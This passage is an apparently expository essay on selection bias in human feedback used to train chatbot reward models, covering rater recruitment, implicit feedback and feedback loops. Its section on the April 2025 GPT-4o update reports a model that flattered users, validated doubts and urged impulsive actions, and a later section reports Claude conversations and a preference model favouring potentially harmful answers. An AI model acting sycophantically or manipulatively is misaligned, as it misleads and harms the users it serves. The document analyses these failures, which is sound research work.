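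Three assumptions are enough to learn that average from recorded choices. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those answers. *Unconfoundedness* means that the prompt and answers a person sees are unrelated to what that person would choose. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing, which is unrealistic because the number of possible texts is practically endless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about a text that affects the choice. Positivity then requires only that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing.

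These assumptions concern what people see, and they don't make the respondents resemble the target population. For that, responding must be unrelated to preference among people with the same recorded traits. Every kind of person in the target population must also have some chance of being observed, which is the positivity assumption applied to people. If light users never responded, no analysis of the heavy users' responses could reveal the 40%.

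Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations of features are rare. They simulated preferences that depended on an answer's truthfulness and, more heavily, on how well it followed instructions. When the two features were unrelated in the training data, the reward model predicted 64.5% of choices correctly in test pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy on these pairs was 57.8%. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would not have noticed the problem.

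Unconfoundedness fails when a trait of the user affects both the prompt they write and the answer they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their comparisons may learn to favor jargon for niche topics rather than for experts. A patient who asks the same question would then get an answer suited to experts.

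Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main experiment concerns a user's objective and uses the public dataset HH-RLHF. In one part of the dataset, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which answer was less harmful. The type of prompt therefore always matches the objective. Other researchers had added simulated judgements that broke this link by scoring requests for assistance on harmlessness and provocations on helpfulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed these with the original judgements in training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying the share in which prompt and objective matched.

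They trained three reward models, all of which received the user's objective as an input. The simplest processed the objective together with the text. The second formed a single description of the text and passed it to separate outputs for the two objectives. The third added adversarial training, in which another network is trained to predict the objective from that description, while the reward model is trained to make the prediction fail. This discourages the reward model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. The table gives each model's accuracy on comparisons in which the prompt and objective did not match, where random guessing would be 50% accurate.

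| Share of matching comparisons in training | Simple model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When all the training comparisons were matched, the models scored between 64% and 68% on matched comparisons and little better than chance on mismatched ones. A better design recovered several points, but only if the training data contained some mismatched comparisons. A modest number of randomly assigned prompts could therefore help, much as a few scheduled visits reduced the bias in simulated health records. The experiment was easier than real life because the models were given each user's objective, which real users seldom state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, or inferring the objective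 from their history and background.

### Checking for informative selection

Vader and colleagues recommend three steps for health data that arrive at irregular times: diagram how the observations probably arise, check whether the outcome is related to the observation process, and account for any relation in the analysis. They applied the steps to 271 children with transplanted organs to test whether steroid treatment was associated with cytomegalovirus in the blood. Doctors tested some children far more often than others. The unadjusted rate of infection was 1.83 times as high with steroids (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.28). Inverse intensity weighting, which gives less weight to periods of frequent testing, lowered the ratio to 1.37 (0.73 to 2.57). A resampling method gave 1.40. The adjustment removed the apparent evidence of a link, but the intervals overlap so much that the study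 is more useful as an example of the procedure than as a measurement of the bias.

For the chatbot, the simplest diagram is

response ← frequency of use → preference

If this diagram is complete, response and preference are unrelated among people who use the chatbot equally often. The diagram is incomplete if preference also affects response directly, for example because people who dislike long answers complain while satisfied people say nothing. To draw the diagram, the developer has to decide whether an arrow from preference to response is plausible.

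Vader and colleagues note that the second step can be a graph or a statistical test. The developer can see from its logs, which include users who gave no feedback, that 10% of heavy users responded but only 1% of light users did. Among those who responded, 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users chose the longer answer. Frequency of use causes an error only if both differences are present.

As with unrecorded body weights, no such test can rule out that preference directly affects whether a user responds. The developer could compare users who responded at once with those who responded only after a reminder. A clear difference in their preferences would be a warning sign, but finding none would be only weak reassurance, because people who ignore reminders may differ from both groups. This possibility also limits the third step, because weighting by frequency of use corrects only for selection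 that operates through frequency of use.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

The most serious objection to borrowing methods from health research is that a preference may not exist until someone is asked for it. A patient has a blood glucose level whether or not anyone tests it. But a person who has never considered whether a chatbot should take sides in a moral dispute may form a view only when shown two answers, and might have formed a different one if the wording had been different. If that person gives no feedback, it is unclear what a correction for the missing response would recover.

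Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should establish whether responses reflect preferences before considering how to combine them. They cite survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. They distinguish among genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, responses with no preference behind them, and errors such as misreading the task.

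Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all four categories in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. Of 683 pairs in which the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the exchanges were exactly the same. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no preference behind them, 14 were constructed, 4 were errors and 1 was genuine but unsettled. These proportions do not describe ratings in general, because the 44 cases were selected because their scores disagreed. The categories also depend on the researchers'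 reading of each exchange.

Wording mattered in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. In 17% of cases, the same person gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swapped a person's choice for the rejected option. Participants comparing unfamiliar texts failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of their choices were not firmly held, though it doesn't prove that they had no preference, since they may have forgotten which of two similar texts they picked.

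A missing value can still be defined, in a weaker sense, as the answer a person would give to a particular question with particular wording and a particular pair of answers on the screen. This is the potential choice in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework, and it can be a probability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Weighting and modelling can estimate how people who gave no feedback would have answered under the same conditions, but the estimate still depends on those conditions. The developer therefore has to specify the question's wording and layout as part of the target, along with the population and the unit.

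When people have no view, even a perfect correction for selection recovers only their random choices. Suppose half of the light users in the running example choose at random and so split evenly. For 40% of all light users to pick the longer answer, 30% of the other half must prefer it. Among the 6,000 people who have a view, 1,400 heavy users and 1,200 light users prefer the longer answer, or 43%. A developer who weights the responses correctly will get 46%, the right figure for all users, but won't know that the figure is 43% among those who have a view. Offering a "no preference" button or repeating a few questions would help to separate the two groups.

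Consistency checks also miss cases where people hold stable views about different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give consistent answers if tested again. Giving more weight to an underrepresented group doesn't solve this if its members were in effect answering a different question.

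Removing inconsistent raters is also a form of selection. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and dropping highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher scores may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the dropped raters had no real views, removing them brings the average closer to the truth, but if they were lenient people with hesitant but genuine views, removing them introduces the same covariance between being counted and preference that produced the 61%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether reward models improve when developers filter or down-weight such raters.

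## Find out who is missing among paid and volunteer raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters affects only people who have already found the work, qualified for it and completed it. Many others never get that far. A rater needs a suitable device, a language the project uses and some free time, and must then hear about the work, get through any screening, stay with the project and pass its quality checks. Even among those who do, some supply hundreds of judgements and others only one.

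OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example of a narrow rater pool. According to Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, its human feedback came from about 40 mostly English-speaking people, and its developers said this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. Later projects have recruited far more widely but still miss people.

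### Language, time and hearing about the work

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen participation by recruiting 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants described their background and views in a survey, then talked with chatbots and rated the answers. Prolific could supply samples matched to the census only for Britain and the United States. Its members in other countries were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas to balance the world's regions.

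The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Researchers using quotas can only choose among the people a platform already has. Someone who speaks no English, or who can't spare the 70 minutes the task took on average, had almost no chance of taking part. Positivity fails for such people, so weighting cannot make up for their absence.

Local recruitment doesn't always remove the language barrier. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used local residents as raters but required them to be fully bilingual in English and the local language. This excluded Tamil speakers who know no English, although they probably depend most on the quality of a chatbot's Tamil. To see who is missing at this stage, a developer has to compare the raters with a census or a survey of users, using the same categories. *Pluralis* could not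 make this comparison uniformly because the demographic data on its raters differed between regions.

People also have to hear about a study and find it interesting. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that advises German voters. The study recruited 331 people on Prolific, using separate tasks for six combinations of education and sex to limit over-representation. Even so, 88% of them had already used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German website that matches voters with parties, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters. Perhaps politically interested people chose this study, or perhaps Prolific's members are unusually engaged in politics. A record of who saw the invitation and who accepted it would help separate the two explanations.

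### Screening and quality checks

Screening rules can exclude most of a population while leaving the sample balanced on one visible trait. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how AI-written arguments affect people's judgements, recruited equal numbers of men and women. Participants had to live in the United States, speak English as their primary language, have no literacy difficulties, hold a degree and have an approval rate of at least 99% on Prolific. These rules may suit an experiment on reading arguments, but feedback from the same pool would provide little evidence of what people without degrees want from a chatbot.

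Selecting raters for their agreement with others, or with the developer, is riskier because it selects on the judgements themselves. Suppose 70% of 1,000 applicants prefer detailed answers, as does the developer who wrote the screening test. If 80% of them pass but only 40% of those who prefer brief answers do, 560 of the 680 successful applicants, or 82%, prefer detail. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts InstructGPT's use of agreement with the approach of Anthropic, which in 2022 did not filter by agreement and chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. That isn't neutral either, since people who write sophisticated dialogues may also like sophisticated answers. A developer can check for such effects by keeping the test results of rejected applicants and hiring a few of them at random for comparison.

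Quality checks during a study often remove few people. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected judgements from 23,404 people on Prolific, the company where all three work. An AI model checked for low-effort messages, such as single words or repeated text. Participants had to leave after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. In the German study, attention checks removed 19 of 350 people, or 5%.

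With these counts, a reader can calculate how much the removals could have distorted the results. Removing 1.6% of people cannot shift a percentage by more than 1.6 points, even if everyone removed disagreed with everyone who remained. A reader cannot calculate such a limit for applicants whom a vendor turned away without counting them.

### Staying, and how much each person supplies

Two years after PRISM, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 of the original 1,500 participants, or 35%. Those who returned may have had different preferences from those who did not. Researchers can check this by comparing the two groups' original ratings, because PRISM stored each person's ratings under a pseudonymous identifier.

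People who stay may also change how they judge. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Controlling for the prompt's language, content and difficulty made little difference.

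The share rose partly because voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But it also rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, compared with their own earlier votes. Among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This drift would therefore affect a reward model trained only on comparisons less than one trained on ratings of whether an answer is acceptable. Detecting the drift requires a date on each judgement.

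Working conditions might also affect raters' judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that sustained psychological strain could change the preferences raters report. Its evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review harmful material. Direct evidence about preference ranking is limited, so the paper calls for audits of raters' conditions.

A few prolific raters can supply much of a dataset. In Chen and colleagues' Arena data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes. By contrast, on Showdown, a comparison site run by the data company Scale AI, people with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The two figures are not strictly comparable because Arena's log identifies voters by network address, while Showdown allows each verified person one account.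 A whole school may therefore count as one voter on Arena, and someone who votes at home and at work may count as two.

When a few people supply many of the ratings, it matters only if they judge differently from everyone else. Dropping the most active 1% of raters from the Arena data barely changed how fast harsh verdicts rose, which went from 1.71 to 1.65 points a month, but that doesn't show whether those raters prefer the same models as everyone else. With a persistent identifier for each rater, a developer can test this and, if necessary, give each person equal weight.

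### Who comes to public comparison sites

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena's data come from people who decided both to use the site and to vote. Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, which gives people who are curious about AI models an extra reason to vote.

Arena's voters are hard to describe because the public log that Chen and colleagues used includes the prompt's language and the time of the vote, but not the voter's age, education or occupation. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) contrasts Showdown with platforms that "draw mostly tech enthusiasts", a plausible description of Arena that the log cannot confirm.

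Scale AI has published a profile of Showdown's users. Of these, 88.6% have a college degree and 56.6% an advanced or professional one. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Asia accounts for 32% of them, North America for 25% and Europe for 20%. The pool is international, but it consists of people who were already contributors to Scale AI, a data company. They vote without pay but get free access to models they would otherwise have to pay for.

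The French government's comparison site, compar:IA, is meant for the general public. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that it drew more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with 89% of the data in French. Schools and universities use the site widely, and a national digital-skills platform was expected to bring it more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts.

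Termignon and colleagues say that visitors tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools reinforces this. They cannot measure the imbalance because the site requires no account and collects no demographic information. This makes it easy to take part but rules out weighting the votes to match the French population. They are considering optional questions about users, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

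They also list possible biases in what people ask. Visitors know that the site may publish their prompts, so they tend to avoid confidential and work-related questions, and few prompts concern law or healthcare. The site then removes the conversations in which a filter detects personal data, about 5% of the total, along with their votes. This probably removes a larger share of the conversations in which people describe their own circumstances. The people whose conversations remain may be testing the models with short, artificial prompts instead of trying to get something done.

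Other biases on the list concern how people judge, and better recruitment would not necessarily reduce them. Visitors may favour answers that are long, confident or full of emojis, and may vote without reading both. Termignon and colleagues also suggest that slow answers may lose votes. Scale AI found the opposite on Showdown, where users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI cautions that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

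Most use of compar:IA produces no judgement. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes a later release with 641,277 conversation turns but about 208,000 reactions. Keeping only French comparisons with a clear winner left 137,293. Excluding ties is a further form of selection. In Petrova and colleagues' study, people aged 55 and over declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34, so excluding ties would discard a slightly larger share of the older group's judgements.

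### What AI companies disclose about their raters

Outsiders can check few of these selection steps for commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most explained how raters expressed their preferences, but they included little about how the companies selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. The study also found that more recent documents contained less detail about how the companies collected human feedback.

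In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least disclosed topics. Part of the fall may be because the index added companies and revised its questions. Developers can learn more than outsiders because they can require detailed records in their contracts with data vendors.

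### Whether a skewed pool changes the result

As the covariance formula showed, a difference between raters and the target population causes an error only if it is related to preference. For a trait that divides people into two groups, the formula reduces to a product of two differences:

error = (group's share of responses − its share of the target population) × (its preference − the other group's preference)

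This assumes that the people who respond are typical of their group. In the earlier chatbot example, the two differences between heavy and light users were 51 and 30 points, which gives the error of 15 points.

Suppose a developer used Showdown's voters to represent a country where 40% of adults have a degree. Graduates would be over-represented by 49 points. If everyone voted equally often and graduates differed from other people by 5 points on some question, the error would be 2.4 points. If they differed by 20 points, it would be almost 10. A table of raters' demographics shows how over-represented graduates are, but not how much their answers differ from other people's. Estimating that difference requires feedback linked to raters' demographics, and it has to be done separately for each kind of question.

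### How much demographic traits explain

PRISM provides some evidence that background matters. Participants' identities were related to the topics they raised, with 11% of the estimated associations statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Of the 21 models ranked, one placed seven positions lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another placed seven positions higher among those in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings of the top ten models, so chance may account for part of these shifts.

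Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects other people. They drew samples from the American participants, let each sample pick its highest-rated model, and measured how well that model suited the rest. Samples of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative samples of 100 people. Samples of 100 white people appeared to choose at least as well for the whole population, but worse for people who were not white, so an average over everyone can hide harm to a minority. Much of the disagreement would remain whoever the raters were, since even the most popular model was people's top choice only 45% of the time.

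Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models in Britain and the United States and found that rankings differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in preference could move them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may reflect what they asked about.

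Occupation has a detectable but small average effect on which model people choose. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed about 108,000 Showdown comparisons and found that profession helped predict a person's choice even after they accounted for topic. The test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 expected by chance. They did not report the size of the effect, but if the test used all the comparisons, the statistic implies that profession closed about 0.2% of the gap between guessing at random and predicting every choice with certainty. This average can hide larger differences on particular tasks. On coding questions, software engineers gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models noticeably higher scores than other people did.

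Other studies have found little or no difference between groups of raters. *HumT DumT* (2025) used PRISM to examine whether people prefer answers with a more human-like tone, and found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individuals perceive texts, and found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their judgements. It notes that some earlier studies credited demographics with improving predictions without checking whether an identifier for each rater would improve them as much. That check matters because a detailed profile may fit only one person in a dataset, and a model can then use it to learn that person's habits without learning anything about the group.

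PRISM-X tested whether information about individuals helps a language model give them answers they like. Each of the 530 participants talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one was tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and one was also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant, which contained either demographic facts alone or those facts and a summary of the participant's preferences.

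People preferred both tuned models to the other two, but adapting to the individual was only slightly better than using everyone's ratings. The type of written description made little difference. These results don't show that everyone wants the same thing, because each person had supplied only a few conversations, which may be too few to learn from, and both tuned models had become wordier and more flattering, which many people reward. Kirk and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-4o, simulate each participant from their profile. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual judgements much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow.

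Demographic traits therefore matter for some questions and hardly at all for others. A pool that matches the census can still be unrepresentative if its members are unusually interested in AI or politics, as the German study's participants were. A developer should measure the traits most likely to affect both whether people take part and the preference being measured, including how often people use AI and what they use it for.

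### What a dataset must record

Before anyone can correct for missing raters, the dataset needs:

- **The target population**, with outside figures for the traits that the correction will use.
- **A pseudonymous identifier** for each rater that stays the same across sessions.
- **Raters' traits**, such as age, education, languages, country, occupation and use of AI, in the same categories as the outside figures.
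- **Recruitment counts**: how many people saw the invitation, applied, failed screening and left, by channel and by group where possible.
- **Screening and quality rules**, with the judgements they removed kept in a separate file.
- **Every comparison shown**, including ties and skipped votes, with a note of who wrote the prompt and who or what chose the models.
- **The circumstances of each judgement**: its date, the wording of the question, the instructions, the pay and the working conditions.

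## Find out which users leave a signal in ordinary use

A data company knows whom it invited to rate answers and whom it turned away. Nobody recruits ordinary chatbot users, but they too drop out at several steps before their preferences can reach a model. The service must operate where they live, and they must start using it. Their account and settings must allow training. They must then open a session and react to an answer, and the reaction must pass the developer's filters. Published statistics cover the early steps much better than the later ones.

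### Who uses ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes regular usage statistics under the name Signals. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people used ChatGPT by August 2026. People aged 18 to 24 send about a third of messages worldwide and just under half in India, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026. In France and Czechia, however, the share from people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

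These shares count messages, as OpenAI notes in its data dictionary, so they don't show how many people belong to each age group. If each user aged 18 to 24 sent twice as many messages as each older user, a third of the messages would come from a fifth of the users. The age figures also leave out anyone under 18 and anyone who didn't state an age.

More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so a pool of raters who all speak English, such as PRISM's, is a poor match for ChatGPT's users. The same release reports that usage has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But Signals doesn't break down usage by users' own income, so the new users in a poor country could mostly be its wealthier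 residents. Signals ranks countries by messages per person. Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd in early 2026, but its rank doesn't measure how many Haitians have never used ChatGPT.

### Which accounts and settings allow training

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out or chooses a temporary chat. It excludes conversations from business accounts, and from software that uses its programming interface, unless the organisation opts in. If one person asks for help with a spreadsheet through an employer's business account and another asks for the same help through a personal account, by default only the conversation from the personal account can influence the next model. About 30% of messages from personal accounts are about work, but people whose employers pay for a business account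 are probably still underrepresented.

OpenAI's page does not give the share of users who opt out of training, and the Signals statistics exclude those users (OpenAI, 2026). So nobody can use the published figures to check whether users who opt out are older than those who remain, or ask about different things.

The opt-out has one exception, which is that OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it. Suppose a user who has opted out has 100 conversations, is happy with 98, and presses thumbs-down in the other two. Only those two are available for training, whereas an equally satisfied user who never opted out supplies all 100. The exception respects the user's choice to send feedback, but it makes a mostly satisfied user look dissatisfied in the training data.

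### How often users react

People who keep using ChatGPT also supply more material. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start, according to OpenAI's June figures. Very few of these messages probably come with an explicit rating, judging by a study at Google.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. They randomly sampled 372 users who had made more than 10 requests. These users had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns in total. They pressed a thumbs button on about 200 turns (0.6%) and in about 2% of conversations. The median was 10 requests, so the sample leaves out roughly the lighter half of users. The rate may differ among those users and on a public chatbot.

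Nam and colleagues then looked for feedback in the developers' own messages, using a language model to classify the sentiment of every message that followed an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% were positive, together more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. Its accuracy was 85% for negative messages and 69% for positive ones.

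Negative conversations were also longer, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Frustration may prolong a conversation, as illness leads to more doctor visits. But a long conversation also gives the user more chances to say something negative, just as frequent visits give doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. The association in the logs is not enough to separate the two explanations.

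How often people comment on answers also depends on the service. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that feedback was more frequent in WildChat at every stage of a conversation. A developer therefore can't apply a response probability from one product to another.

### Complaints in WildChat

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, turned such comments into training data. They started with 148,715 WildChat conversations where the user wrote more than once. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error or asking for a revision. An earlier project derived these signs from conversations that users rated with a thumbs button, so the method may miss people who express displeasure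 differently from those who press buttons. GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though less well on dissatisfaction than on satisfaction.

It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. About 87% of conversations contained neither. Shi and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to give feedback when dissatisfied, and list this as a selection bias in their dataset.

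The counts alone don't prove Shi and colleagues' claim that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a signal, because nobody knows how satisfied the silent users were. If half of all the conversations were unsatisfying, then 18% of the unsatisfying ones contained a complaint and 7% of the satisfying ones contained thanks or something similar. If only a tenth were unsatisfying, the figures would be 91% and 4%. The two rates would be equal if 71% of conversations were unsatisfying, and the claim holds if the true share was lower, which seems likely. However, GPT-4 counted any request for a revision as dissatisfaction, and some people who ask for a second draft are happy with the first.

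Shi and colleagues built each training pair by using an answer that had drawn a complaint as the rejected answer. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and wrote the preferred answer. This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the smaller models to be tuned wrote both answers, and the researchers discarded pairs in which the preferred answer did not meet the user's wishes. This filter removed between 43% and 55% of the pairs, depending on the model. It improves the quality of the pairs, but it also removes the preferences that are hardest for the model to satisfy.

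Models tuned on the complaints improved on the originals on general benchmarks. A version of Meta's Llama 3 tuned on the GPT-4 pairs also beat one tuned on preferences generated entirely by AI in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%. Its share of wins rose to 50.8% when the AI judge could see what the original users had asked for. However, the test conversations also came from users who had complained, and the researchers kept those whose wishes were most typical of their topic. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about users who were content or who wanted something unusual.

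### Where the comparison with doctors' visits holds

Patients go to the doctor because of symptoms, much as chatbot users write again because an answer was wrong or incomplete. Healthy people and satisfied users therefore leave little data. In the extreme case, a conversation has only one user message. WildFeedback excludes these conversations because they contain no user reply to analyse, although many probably ended because the answer was good.

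A user's silence is as ambiguous as a gap in a health record. Some users who stop writing have given up, so a developer who treats all silence as satisfaction will overlook the people the model served worst.

The comparison with health records is weaker here because a patient is usually ill before seeing the doctor, whereas the model's own answer provokes the complaint. Each new model therefore changes who complains and about what, so response probabilities estimated under one model may be wrong for the next. For example, if an update fixes arithmetic errors, users will complain less about arithmetic, and a developer who keeps tuning on complaints will get little evidence that users value correct sums.

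### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving thumbs ratings began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then powered much of ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable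 answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI suspects that these changes contributed.

Tests before the release didn't stop it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. But it scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

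OpenAI's explanation of this episode contains no evidence that the users who press thumbs buttons are unrepresentative. It doesn't give the number of people who pressed the buttons or compare them with the people who didn't. Ratings could have favored flattery even if every user had rated every answer. The test on a small group of users offers a slight hint of this, because OpenAI says that such tests also track usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything. But OpenAI didn't publish the separate results.

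### Who reacts and what people reward

Two different biases can produce identical feedback. Suppose 60% of ratings favour a flattering answer over a candid one. This could happen if only 40% of users prefer the flattering answer but they react 2.25 times as often as the rest. The developer then has a selection problem, and correct weighting would bring the figure down to 40%. It could also happen if 60% of users prefer the flattering answer and everyone is equally likely to react. In that case there is no selection error, and weighting would leave the figure at 60%. If the developer still thinks flattery is bad for users, it needs either a different measure of what is good for them, such as a question asked a week later, or an explicit rule against flattery.

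The ratings themselves can't show which case applies, so the developer would again need answers from a random sample of users.

Evidence from Claude mainly concerns what people reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. In separate conversations, some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a thumbs-up given at the time can't record that later regret.

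Selection could still contribute, since the comparison includes only conversations that somebody chose to rate. People who rely heavily on Claude may be especially likely to press thumbs-up when it tells them what to do. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it too sometimes scored the answer with more potential for harm higher. No users chose whether to give feedback in that test, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

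Selection matters more for Sharma and colleagues' finding that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the feedback data over the year, particularly after May 2025. They caution that a change in who submits feedback might account for some of the rise. Similarly, a hospital might see more severe cases each year because the town's health has worsened or because different people are coming in.

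### How a model can drive away the users it serves badly

People who dislike a model can leave, and the developer then stops receiving their feedback. The next model is trained on feedback from those who remain. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that the users stay the same while the developer collects feedback.

In the earlier chatbot example, 46% of the 10,000 users prefer the longer answer. Because heavy users respond more often, 61% of the 280 responses favour it, so the developer makes longer answers the standard. We assume that in each round, 90% of the users who like the standard stay, compared with 70% of the others, regardless of how much they use the chatbot, and that nobody new joins.

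| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer longer answers | 4,600 | 4,140 | 3,726 |
| Users who prefer shorter answers | 5,400 | 3,780 | 2,646 |
| Share of users who prefer longer answers | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Expected responses | 280 | 230 | 192 |
| Share of responses for longer answers | 61% | 67% | 72% |

After one round, most of the remaining users prefer longer answers, so the developer's conclusion, which was wrong at first, is now true of current users. Even a perfect survey of them would confirm it, and weighting the responses to match them would give 52%. To recover the original 46%, the developer would have to include the people who left in the target population.

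Selective feedback started the loop in this example, but the loop can start without it. If the developer had surveyed everyone and made shorter answers the standard, the users who prefer longer ones would have left faster than other users. Their share would have fallen from 46% to 40% after one round and 34% after two.

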